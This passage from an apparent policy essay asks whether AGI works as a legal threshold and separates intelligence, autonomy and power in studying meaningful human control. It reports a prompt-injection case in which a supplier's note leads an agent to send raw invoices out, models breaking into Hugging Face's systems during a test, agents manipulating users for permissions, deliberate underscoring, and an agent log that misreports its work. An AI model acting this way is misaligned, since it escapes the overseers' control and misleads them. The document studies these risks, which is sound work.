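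OpenAI had discovered the effect before the launch. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games when engineers turned on the same features. Without them, the model lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. Many news reports later compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with a score of 7.8 per cent for the earlier model, although Astra's score came from the adapter and the earlier model's came from the standard harness. The Next Web admitted that it had made this comparison too.

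Both set-ups are reasonable. Human players can remember their plans between moves, and OpenAI's customers normally use its models with the memory features on. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But if the law treated a high score on this test as the arrival of AGI, an engineer could make a model qualify by changing two settings, without changing the model itself.

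ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra to be AGI, even with the higher score. The foundation warned when it introduced the test that a near-perfect result would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. The test's games have fixed rules and definite endings, while much of what people do has neither. The foundation is now working out what the next tests should cover. Because it gave its warning in advance, this is not another case of changing the threshold for AGI after a machine has reached it.

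It is also somewhat unclear which system people should be judging. Within days of the September statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. The company said that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proposed proof, and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society rightly notes that Astra alone may not have an ability that several systems showed together.

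### The case against AGI as a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, in May 2025 that nobody would know when AGI had been built. OpenAI's model o3 had just set off a round of claims that AGI had arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor sorted definitions of AGI into three kinds and found a serious fault in each.

Some definitions of AGI, including the one in OpenAI's charter, depend on a system's impact. Narayanan and Kapoor think impact is the right thing to care about, but they point out that it isn't a property of the system alone. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people allow it to run large experiments on patients. Laboratory tests therefore can't show whether a system meets such a definition. That becomes clear only after people have used the system across the economy, which is too late for the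 threshold to serve as a warning.

Other definitions depend on internal properties that are hard to observe, such as whether a system really understands causes or learns as people do. A system could also transform society while lacking some abilities that a toddler has, so anyone who waited for a humanlike mind might miss the change.

Most definitions of AGI depend on behaviour, which in practice is measured by test scores. This encourages companies to build systems that score well on the tests but are not much use elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a more competent version of o3 that is superhuman at chess because it can download a chess program. Such a system might meet several definitions of AGI and still fail badly at many ordinary jobs.

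They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which gave the Manhattan Project a real milestone. Nobody who saw the explosion could doubt that the bomb worked, and its use helped end a war and soon changed relations between states. They argue that AGI would have no such visible moment, and that its effects would come slowly because businesses would need decades to reorganise around it, as they did with electricity. They say a company's announcement that it has built AGI is therefore "not an actionable event", since it gives businesses, lawmakers and safety staff no reason to do anything differently.

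The events of September 2026 mostly support their view of the announcement. OpenAI added safeguards when it launched Astra, and the public version refuses to write working demonstrations of software attacks. But the company explained this by the model's cybersecurity rating and did not cite Brockman's opinion that AGI had arrived.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the effects will be slow is less secure, because it is a forecast. Some of their evidence is out of date, including the remark that nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel. They also accept that some effects might arrive suddenly if AI systems could improve themselves without limit, and they want early warning of that. They add that definitions of AGI wouldn't provide it, since a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being AGI. Their wider argument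 about safety relies on separating what a system can do from the power people give it through access and permissions.

### When a contract depended on AGI

For almost seven years, an announcement of AGI would have had a practical effect under at least one contract, the one between Microsoft and OpenAI. AGI would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights, so OpenAI stood to gain if AGI came early, and Microsoft if it came late.

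Until October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit board could declare AGI on its own, according to the technology writer Siegler. The reported profit test of 2023 was more exact, since accountants can verify whether profits have reached $100 billion, but it did not measure intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the iPhone earns billions of dollars without being intelligent.

Microsoft and OpenAI then changed the terms twice in six months. They announced the first revision in October 2025 and the second in matching statements in April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

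| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether AGI has arrived | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel verifies it | No mention of AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
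| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Cloud services | Microsoft's Azure keeps exclusive rights to OpenAI's programming interface until AGI | OpenAI may serve customers through any cloud provider |

The first revision had already weakened the clause considerably, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products whatever the panel decided. AGI still mattered for research methods, revenue and Azure's exclusive role. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged. Two months later the published terms included neither. Neither company said explicitly that the clause had ended, but Siegler and Willison both conclude that it has. Siegler writes that a date, 2032, has replaced it.

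The parties may have given up on AGI as a threshold for reasons other than the difficulty of defining it. OpenAI also wanted to sell its products through other cloud companies, and Siegler finds it hard to tell whether the new date reflects doubt about AGI or a feeling that it no longer matters for business. The panel might have worked, since courts often apply vague terms such as "reasonable" by asking qualified people to judge the case in front of them, but OpenAI made no declaration for this panel to judge. Still, two companies with billions of dollars at stake had every reason to find a usable test for AGI, and they settled on a date instead.

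### "Super Intelligence" in the US government

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not in statutes. The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, cites the abilities of today's leading systems as the reason for the change. The newspaper describes the aim as improving the technology's poor public image.

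In the order, "Super Intelligence" covers whatever existing law means by "artificial intelligence", so the legal meaning did not change, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. The definition includes any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, so a program that suggests films would qualify. Researchers use "superintelligence" for something well beyond AGI, a machine that outclasses every human expert, but federal documents may now use the term for a film recommender.

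Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Giella also mentions a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that superintelligence is coming soon. Wang was referring to technology that nobody has yet, while the president was using the word for technology that millions of people already have. A law that imposed duties on developers of "superintelligence" without defining it might therefore apply to nearly every software company or to none.

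For now, the cross-reference to existing law keeps this confusion from changing anyone's legal duties. Lawyers can work with a badly chosen name if it is clearly defined. This suggests that lawmakers could make AGI a usable threshold too, by choosing a definition rather than looking for the term's true meaning.

### What a line needs in order to work

The law often sets sharp thresholds for things that change by degrees. People mature gradually, but in many countries they may vote and sign contracts from their eighteenth birthday. If the law can do this for adulthood, the vagueness of AGI shouldn't rule out using it as a threshold.

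The rule about adulthood works because it uses age, so nobody has to measure maturity. An official can read a date of birth from a document, and nobody can reach eighteen sooner through practice. Age also relates to the rule's purpose, since eighteen-year-olds are generally better able to manage their own affairs than twelve-year-olds. The threshold is usable even though it is unfair to some sensible teenagers.

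A legislature could choose a similar stand-in for AGI. It might require a score of 100 per cent on the Hendrycks test, or adopt the ten tasks proposed by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of general intelligence. Either result would be observable once someone had fixed the questions, the harness and the examiner. The Hendrycks test doesn't currently fix them, because Hendrycks and colleagues invite different people to make and publish their own estimates, which suits research better than law. Aguilera Briones adds that a public standard needs rules about who may certify a result and revise the test, since a company that profits from a particular verdict should not control it. A competent regulator could solve these problems.

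Gaming the test is harder to prevent. A company that wants to announce AGI can train its model on questions similar to those in the test. Examiners can respond by writing new questions, as Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend. But once AGI brings costly legal duties, companies have a reason to score badly. A company might submit its model with the memory features switched off and truthfully say that it used the standard harness. Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 37 points lower when tested that way.

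The greatest difficulty is connecting the AGI threshold to loss of control. The Hendrycks test includes picking the higher of two musical notes, which makes sense in a description of the human mind. A system that failed only the questions on musical judgement would score 99 per cent and would not be AGI, but people would find it no easier to stop than one that scored 100 per cent. Another system might score 100 per cent while running on an isolated computer without access to anyone's accounts. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that can conduct major cyberattacks, and AI that can keep itself running indefinitely, as separate kinds of system that may arrive before or after AGI. Anyone worried about those abilities can test for them directly.

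An AGI threshold could suit other purposes. A government that wanted to change its unemployment benefits once machines did most paid work might reasonably use something like OpenAI's definition and check employment figures, though it would learn late that the threshold had been crossed.

Premise 1 is therefore only partly correct. No agreed point marks the arrival of AGI, but the question could still guide action, because lawmakers could choose a point and attach duties to it. Such a threshold would be a poor way to keep AI under control, because a company could shift a system's score by changing its settings, and a system could become dangerous without ever reaching the threshold.

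## Intelligence, autonomy and power as separate properties

If premise 2 is correct and control depends on autonomy, access and oversight, people should be able to change a system's autonomy or access without changing its intelligence. They clearly can in simple cases, but this is less certain for the most capable systems, which may gain access that nobody gave them.

### Four properties and four systems

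Capability is what a system can do when given a task. *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), divides capability into performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it does that well). Autonomy is how much a system does without someone approving each step. Power is what it can change in the world with the access and permissions it has.

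The chess engine Stockfish beats every human player, but it can change only the position on a board. Morris and colleagues class it as superhuman because of its performance, but also as narrow.

A chatbot that only answers questions is far more general. It can explain a contract, correct a poem and suggest a diagnosis, but someone has to act on what it writes before anything happens.

A trading program that buys shares after three days of falling prices and sells them after three days of rises is simple enough for a student to write in an afternoon. If a fund connects it to a $500 million account and leaves it running, the program has a great deal of autonomy and power but almost no intelligence, and in a crash it would keep buying until the money ran out.

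An agent with administrator rights over a company's computers can delete accounts, read everyone's email and switch off the backups. If it has to ask permission before running each command, it has a lot of power but little autonomy. Someone could remove that requirement by changing one setting, which would give the agent more autonomy without making it more intelligent.

Intelligence, autonomy and power can vary independently, and a system doesn't need much intelligence to cause trouble. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose some control to AI that is far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible.

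### Scales of autonomy

Engineers were grading levels of automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. Several recent papers apply such scales to AI. Morris and colleagues included one alongside their levels of AGI. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades the user's role. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades how much the model decides what a program does next. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) adopts a 1990 scale that concerns a system's goals.

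| Scale | Levels | Bottom | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 6 | A person does everything without AI | The AI works as a fully autonomous agent |
| Feng and colleagues | 5 | The user directs the work and calls on the agent for help | The user can only watch, or switch the agent off |
| Mitchell and colleagues | 5 | The model's output has no effect on what the program does next | The model writes new code and runs it |
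| Adewumi and colleagues | 3 | The system pursues objectives that people set | The system develops its own objectives |

Morris and colleagues argue that greater capability "unlocks" more autonomous uses without determining them. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, learner drivers will still need cars they can drive themselves. But the paper's forecast of when full autonomy would come now looks wrong. Morris and colleagues expected autonomous personal assistants to need a system at least as good as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. Three years later OpenAI was demonstrating an assistant that ran errands, while researchers still disagreed about whether any system was AGI. The top level of autonomy also assumes a system that acts as people want and consults them when it should, but people can let an agent use a credit card unsupervised before such a system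 exists.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that these levels describe how people choose to use a system and leave out the system's own capacity to direct itself. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure the system itself. But the focus on use arguably helps premise 2, because if autonomy is a choice about use, people can choose to allow less of it.

Feng and colleagues describe one agent at five levels of autonomy, keeping its model, tools, computer and task the same. The task is to produce a report on generative AI's effect on the American economy. At level 1, the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2, they share the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3, the user can comment and pause the agent but can't take over. At level 4, the agent comes back to the user only when it is stuck or needs approval, for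 instance at a login page. At level 5, it delivers a finished report. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator, but does so all day without supervision, has more autonomy than one that can browse the web and run code but keeps asking for advice.

The proposed test partly undoes the separation between intelligence and autonomy. An examiner first gives the agent a set of tasks without any help, then adds approvals, then advice, until it succeeds often enough. The help it needed determines its level, with level 5 for an agent that needs none. A better model would usually need less help and score higher for autonomy, even if its developers had changed nothing else.

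Mitchell and her co-authors use a scale of autonomy. At the second level, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has laid down. At higher levels, it chooses which tools to use and how, and then which steps to take and when to stop. The researchers found that risks to privacy, security and safety grow as people give up control, partly because an early mistake carries over into later steps. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy and conclude that nobody should build it, even if AGI arrives. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 approaching Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

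Full autonomy here means the ability to write and run code beyond the limits people have set. Without the condition about limits, ordinary coding agents would qualify, since they already write and run code routinely. An agent that stays inside a sealed test environment isn't fully autonomous in this sense, but it would become so if it got out. The scale doesn't measure what is at stake. A program that decides whether an emergency call goes to a nurse or to a recorded message is on the second level, while an agent that writes its own code to sort holiday photographs could be on the fifth.

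Adewumi and colleagues argue that AI must never be fully autonomous, by which they mean developing its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Yet they accept that an autonomous weapon one level of autonomy lower would threaten humanity's existence if nobody oversaw it, and in that case the danger comes mostly from the weapon.

### What a system can do and what people let it do

Narayanan and Kapoor base their view of safety on the difference between capability and power. They define capability as the capacity to solve a set task correctly, which is a property of the system, and power as the ability to change the surroundings, which depends on how people design the environment the system works in. They apply this distinction to a list that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses to describe "powerful AI". Some items on the list are capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems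 and writing very good novels. Others, such as ordering materials and directing experiments, require somebody to connect the system to a supplier or a laboratory. Since people decide on those connections, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a critical point in AI development after which humanity can't stay in control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them just by improving its own design.

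People who design rules for machines make a similar distinction. *ARC* (2026), a paper on robots, points out that being able to give patients their medicine doesn't give a machine permission to do so, and that a robot trusted to work alone in a warehouse may need supervision in a care home. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that can write a valid order to a stockbroker but has no authority to place one. The paper proposes that software block the order at the point where it would take effect, because a model told that it is only a researcher may not stay in that role.

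With this approach, people can decide which systems need the strictest limits without settling a dispute about intelligence. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found no agreement on which capabilities would let a system escape control, or on how much of each it would need. The team, from Apollo Research, therefore advises governments to start with where people use a system, what it can reach and what it is allowed to do there. An army might use one model to transcribe old documents and another to select targets, and only the second would need the strictest limits.

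### One model under four settings

Suppose a theatre uses a model to handle ticket refunds. A burst pipe forces the theatre to cancel Saturday's matinee, which has sold 300 tickets at £30 each. The manager tells the model that Saturday's show is off and asks it to sort out the refunds. She forgets to mention that the evening performance, which has sold 500 tickets at the same price, is going ahead, so the model takes her to mean both performances.

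When the model can only suggest actions, it produces a list of refunds and a draft email, and a clerk in the box office does the rest. The clerk will probably notice the mistake on reaching the evening bookings, and can stop it by not making the payments. But the clerk may trust the list and work through it without thinking. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, that an agent that only advises can still do harm by making people's decisions worse.

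**It acts after approval.** The model prepares all 800 refunds and waits for the manager to press a button. She can stop everything until she presses it. If she sees "Saturday refunds" and approves the batch, the theatre pays out £15,000 it doesn't owe. A clerk making the payments one by one would have had 500 chances to notice the mistake, while the manager has one. Whether her approval gives her real control depends on what she can see and how much time she has.

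**It acts and reports.** The model pays each refund at once, emails the customer and logs it. It makes 20 refunds a minute, so if the manager opens the log ten minutes after the first wrong payment, 200 payments worth £6,000 have gone out. She can stop the remaining 300 and might recover some of the money, but 200 people have read that their evening out is cancelled, and some have made other plans. Zheng and colleagues would let a supervised agent act without approval only if people can reverse the action or limit the damage. They regard a change to stored code as reversible and a command to a chemical plant as irreversible. A refund with an email is somewhere in between.

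**It runs unattended with payment access.** The manager goes home. The model sends every refund, tells the evening's ushers not to come in and pays the caterer a cancellation fee, which would all be sensible if there were no show. The manager could switch the model off, but she has no reason to until the actors arrive. Until then, only an outsider such as the payment company is likely to step in. Zheng and colleagues expect failures in such arrangements to come more often from the goals and limits people set at the start than from mistakes made during the task, and this failure came from one vague sentence.

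The model and its misunderstanding are the same in all four cases. A more capable model would be more likely to ask which show she meant, which would help under every setting. But if it still misunderstood, the setting would largely determine how much money was spent and who could intervene.

An unattended model can still do less damage than one whose work a manager approves. If the payment company caps refunds at £2,000 a day, the unattended model has to stop after 66, and the theatre loses far less than it would if the manager carelessly approved the whole batch. The cap is inconvenient, because the 300 genuine refunds come to £9,000 and the manager will have to come in and lift it. But it restricts the model's power without anyone watching, provided the model can't get round it.

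### Autonomy as part of AGI

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, treats autonomy as part of what AGI is. He takes the letters to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and focuses on systems with high levels of all three. A game-playing agent can be autonomous and highly intelligent within one game, and an assistant can be general and intelligent but need constant supervision. When he wrote, he thought that only humans combined all three. That combination would allow a machine to replace a person entirely, and he thinks it also carries the greatest risks.

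If Aguirre is right, asking whether a system is AGI already covers much of the question of how to control it, because nobody could establish that a system was AGI without finding out how independently it can act. Aguirre's view conflicts with that of Morris and colleagues, who say AGI is not necessarily autonomous, but is consistent with OpenAI's charter.

The word "autonomy" has two meanings here, however. Feng and colleagues treat it as a matter of design, in which an agent works alone because its developers have arranged for it to do so. Aguirre treats it largely as a skill that depends on abilities such as planning and self-direction. A trainee surgeon may be able to operate alone and still need a supervisor in the room. Similarly, if the theatre's manager learned that its model was AGI, she would know that it could run the box office by itself, but not whether anyone had given it the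 bank details or who would notice a mistake.

Aguirre thinks permissions will stop mattering, at least for a system well beyond human ability, because "we will grant power to it, or it will take it".

### How capability turns into power

His remark describes two routes. In the first, people hand over more as systems improve. Aguirre thinks developers kept their models tool-like partly by design but largely because the models weren't good enough to trust with complex actions. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 97 per cent per step, a 20-step task succeeds only about 54 per cent of the time, and anyone who depends on it has to check the work. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds 98 per cent of the time, and checking starts to look like a waste of money.

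Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to resist this temptation because a badly supervised system can do them serious harm, and they want regulation to strengthen that incentive. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to have the opposite effect, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which advanced systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control. Recent experience favours Stix and colleagues. Mitchell and colleagues reported in 2025 that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that could buy things on their own, for fear that one might empty a bank account. By September 2026 OpenAI was promoting Astra with a video of it booking a tennis court. Still, losing control in this way depends on human decisions, and people can decide otherwise. Zheng and colleagues describe a data engineering agent that their company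 deliberately gave less autonomy than the agent could have handled.

The second route is the more serious objection to premise 2, because nobody decides to open it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent's "action space" as the tools and permissions people have given it and the systems it can talk to. If an agent can break into networks, a list based on its permissions will leave out some of what it can reach. OpenAI's models had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, but they got in. This was a test with weakened safeguards, but it still shows that a system can gain power nobody granted it. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems may also gain permissions by manipulating poorly informed users.

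Narayanan and Kapoor's point about outside limits is strongest for physical things, since redesigning a program does not give it a laboratory. It is weaker for passwords and payment limits, which are enforced by software that another program may be able to defeat. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, calls it deeply wrong to think that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

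Whether an AI system can gain access it wasn't given depends on particular abilities, such as breaking into networks. A narrow program that was excellent at this and hopeless at everything else might obtain many passwords, whereas Stockfish could become a thousand times better at chess and never obtain one. Capability is therefore relevant to control, but that doesn't make general intelligence the thing to watch.

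Capable systems are also harder to check. A chess player can't always tell whether an engine's strange move is brilliant or a mistake, which does no harm because the engine controls only the board. Being equally unsure about a model that runs a power station would be alarming. One of the few arguments that Feng and colleagues offer for a level 5 agent is that a user who can't follow very complex information may introduce errors by intervening. That gives people a reason to step back just when they are least able to see what the system is doing.

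*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses this as a gap between two quantities:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) stands for what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control(t) for the combined ability of developers, governments and others to understand, watch, limit and interrupt those systems. Nobody has units for either, and the paper offers the formula only as shorthand. It is useful for showing how control can get worse while oversight improves, if capability grows faster. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described how a system needs greater abilities to undermine oversight and safeguards as they improve.

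Generality, one of the ingredients of AGI, bears directly on control because it makes a system harder to check. Aguirre observes that a chess program may make surprising moves but will only play chess, whereas a general system can be unpredictable in the kinds of thing it does. An inspector therefore can't list everything to test. But this difficulty grows gradually and was already present in the chatbots of 2023, so it gives no reason to wait for a threshold.

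Premise 2 is therefore defensible only in its narrower reading, that the label AGI adds little once people know a system's abilities, access and overseers. Access has to include whatever the system could get by breaking in or by persuading somebody, so even this reading requires good tests of hacking and manipulation, which people often won't have. A hospital that knows only that a new model matches human experts in almost every field should assume that the model can probably break into a network too. The AGI label would be useful to that hospital, though the result of a hacking test would be more useful.

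## What makes human control meaningful

The theatre manager who approves a batch of mistaken refunds is overseeing her model but may not control it. People who want to watch control instead of AGI need to explain what counts as control. The most developed answer comes from a debate about weapons, where "meaningful human control" came to mean that people understand, can influence and can answer for what a system does.

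### From weapons to other machines

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on autonomy in British weapon systems. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The principle was that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and therefore morally responsible for them. Many states and scholars liked the principle but disagreed about what it required. Some wanted a person to decide shortly before each attack. Others thought commanders could keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures when they chose where to send a weapon, even if nobody took part in the attack itself.

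In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to work out what the term should mean. They began with ways someone can be "in the loop" without being in control. A person may have too little information or too few options, as when their job is to press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Operators may also lack the training to judge what the machine can do. If a court then punishes them for the result, that may be unfair and hard to defend in law.

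Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. This gives them two conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

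### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. Checking this means asking what the system would do if the reasons or the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It got every new picture right, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The theatre's model has a similar fault, because it responded to the word "Saturday" and not to the manager's reason for wanting refunds.

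The relevant reasons may be society's rather than the operator's. A self-driving car should obey society's traffic rules even if its owner would prefer to ignore them. People can also improve tracking without changing the machine. For example, a city can give self-driving cars a separate lane if they can't deal safely with cyclists.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand its capabilities and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had little training with it. The tracing condition is not met, because no one person satisfies both requirements.

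Under tracing, people can control a machine through decisions they make before it starts, even if no one is in charge at the last second. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink before driving.

Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, just as Acemoglu's Corporation X would have control of its AI. The conditions also apply beyond weapons. According to Adewumi and colleagues, the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns argued in 2017 that meaningful human control should guide AI in general. The Delft philosophers apply it to driverless cars and care robots.

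### Approving each action

The most direct form of control is for a person to approve each action before it happens. This control weakens when there are many requests to approve, as it would for a clerk who received 300 a day from an agent.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how well people judge AI agents' requests for permission. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

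Eighty volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests from an AI agent, half of them unsafe. Volunteers accepted 55 per cent of the unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary approval prompt, and 32.5 per cent when they also saw the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's earlier steps. They accepted 24 per cent when the display also combined the relevant steps into one plain statement, though the difference between the last two results could be due to chance. People took longer to decide with the two more detailed displays and rejected slightly more of the legitimate requests. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the display that included the plain statement.

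At 33 seconds each, 300 requests would take the clerk nearly three hours a day. If three of the 300 were unsafe, the clerk would approve about eight unsafe requests in a five-day week with the ordinary prompt, and between three and four with the best display. A real clerk would probably do worse, because the volunteers worked for about 20 minutes and half of what they saw was unsafe, which gave them good reason to stay alert.

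Setting rules for an AI agent in advance may protect people less than approving each action separately. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day in which an agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved every action separately let through about 40 per cent of those seven, and an automated reviewer let through about 46 per cent. A third group, who first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, let through about 60 per cent.

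The rules failed mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133. Some of those approvals may have been sincere, since people can welcome help they didn't ask for. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that people can also approve actions out of habit, fatigue or a wish to get on with the work. Some users of coding agents switch approval off to avoid the burden.

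The clerk with 300 requests is in nearly the same position as the person who presses a button when a light comes on. The record will show a human decision for every action, and the clerk will be blamed for the bad ones, despite having had no realistic chance of seeing what was wrong with many of them. Approval gives people more control when there are few requests and each one shows what will happen if it is approved.

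### Supervising a faster system

A supervisor lets the system work and steps in when something goes wrong. In the first of three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm supervised an agent on three web tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan and take over its browser at any time. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit a technical fault, 16 still ended with a wrong result. In one pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, but the basket held only two.

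Those participants could at least follow what the agent was doing. With a faster system, harm may be done before anyone reacts. The number of actions a system completes after it first goes wrong is roughly

N = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

where r is the number of actions per second, t₁ is the time it takes someone to notice, t₂ the time to decide and t₃ the time for the stop to take effect. An agent that performs a million operations a day, like the one in the Huxiu article, completes about 12 a second. A supervisor who needs five seconds in total is about 60 operations late. This is Wiener's driver, who sees the wall too late to stop the car.

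But speed doesn't rule out meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the systems that steer aircraft away from a collision in less time than a pilot needs to think. Pilots can override these systems but normally defer to them in an emergency. Much of a pilot's control comes from checking before take-off that the equipment will let them do what they ought to do. Pilots also depend on the engineers and inspectors who worked on the aircraft before them. Similarly, a slow supervisor can control a fast agent if somebody has limited in advance what the agent can do, as the theatre's payment company does with a daily cap on refunds.

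Someone still has to handle whatever the limits don't cover, and that person may be out of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does by itself, the less its operators practise the skills they need when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that the same is happening to people who oversee AI agents, and recommends rotating overseers and keeping up their skills in the work the agents do.

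### Reviewing finished work

A reviewer checks an agent's work after it has finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Across the 71 of these tasks with a usable outcome, participants fixed 28 defects and missed 43. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the work at four or five out of five.

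Time spent on a task was a better sign of success than confidence. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the defects and beginners 17 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no difference. Seeing an agent fail may also have helped briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, but the result fits the interviews, in which people said they stopped checking once an agent seemed to be doing well.

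Better displays may not solve this. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a redesigned summary of an agent's work that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The participants found errors faster than with the old display but were not noticeably more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Reviewing an AI system's actions afterwards is a reasonable form of control when people can still undo them. Even a perfect review can't repair an irreversible action, so it mainly helps people set better limits next time.

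*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for consisting mostly of artificial checking tasks or theory. That is a fair criticism of these experiments, because in most of them the researchers planted the errors and the participants had little at stake. People at work have more to lose from a mistake, but they also work longer days and meet errors less often, so it is hard to tell whether they would do better or worse than the participants.

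### Why a legal duty to oversee may fail

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists were studying automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes several of the experiments. In a 1999 aviation study, people with an automated aid followed recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves, and cross-checked less than people without one. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to make pretrial decisions from case files, with or without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

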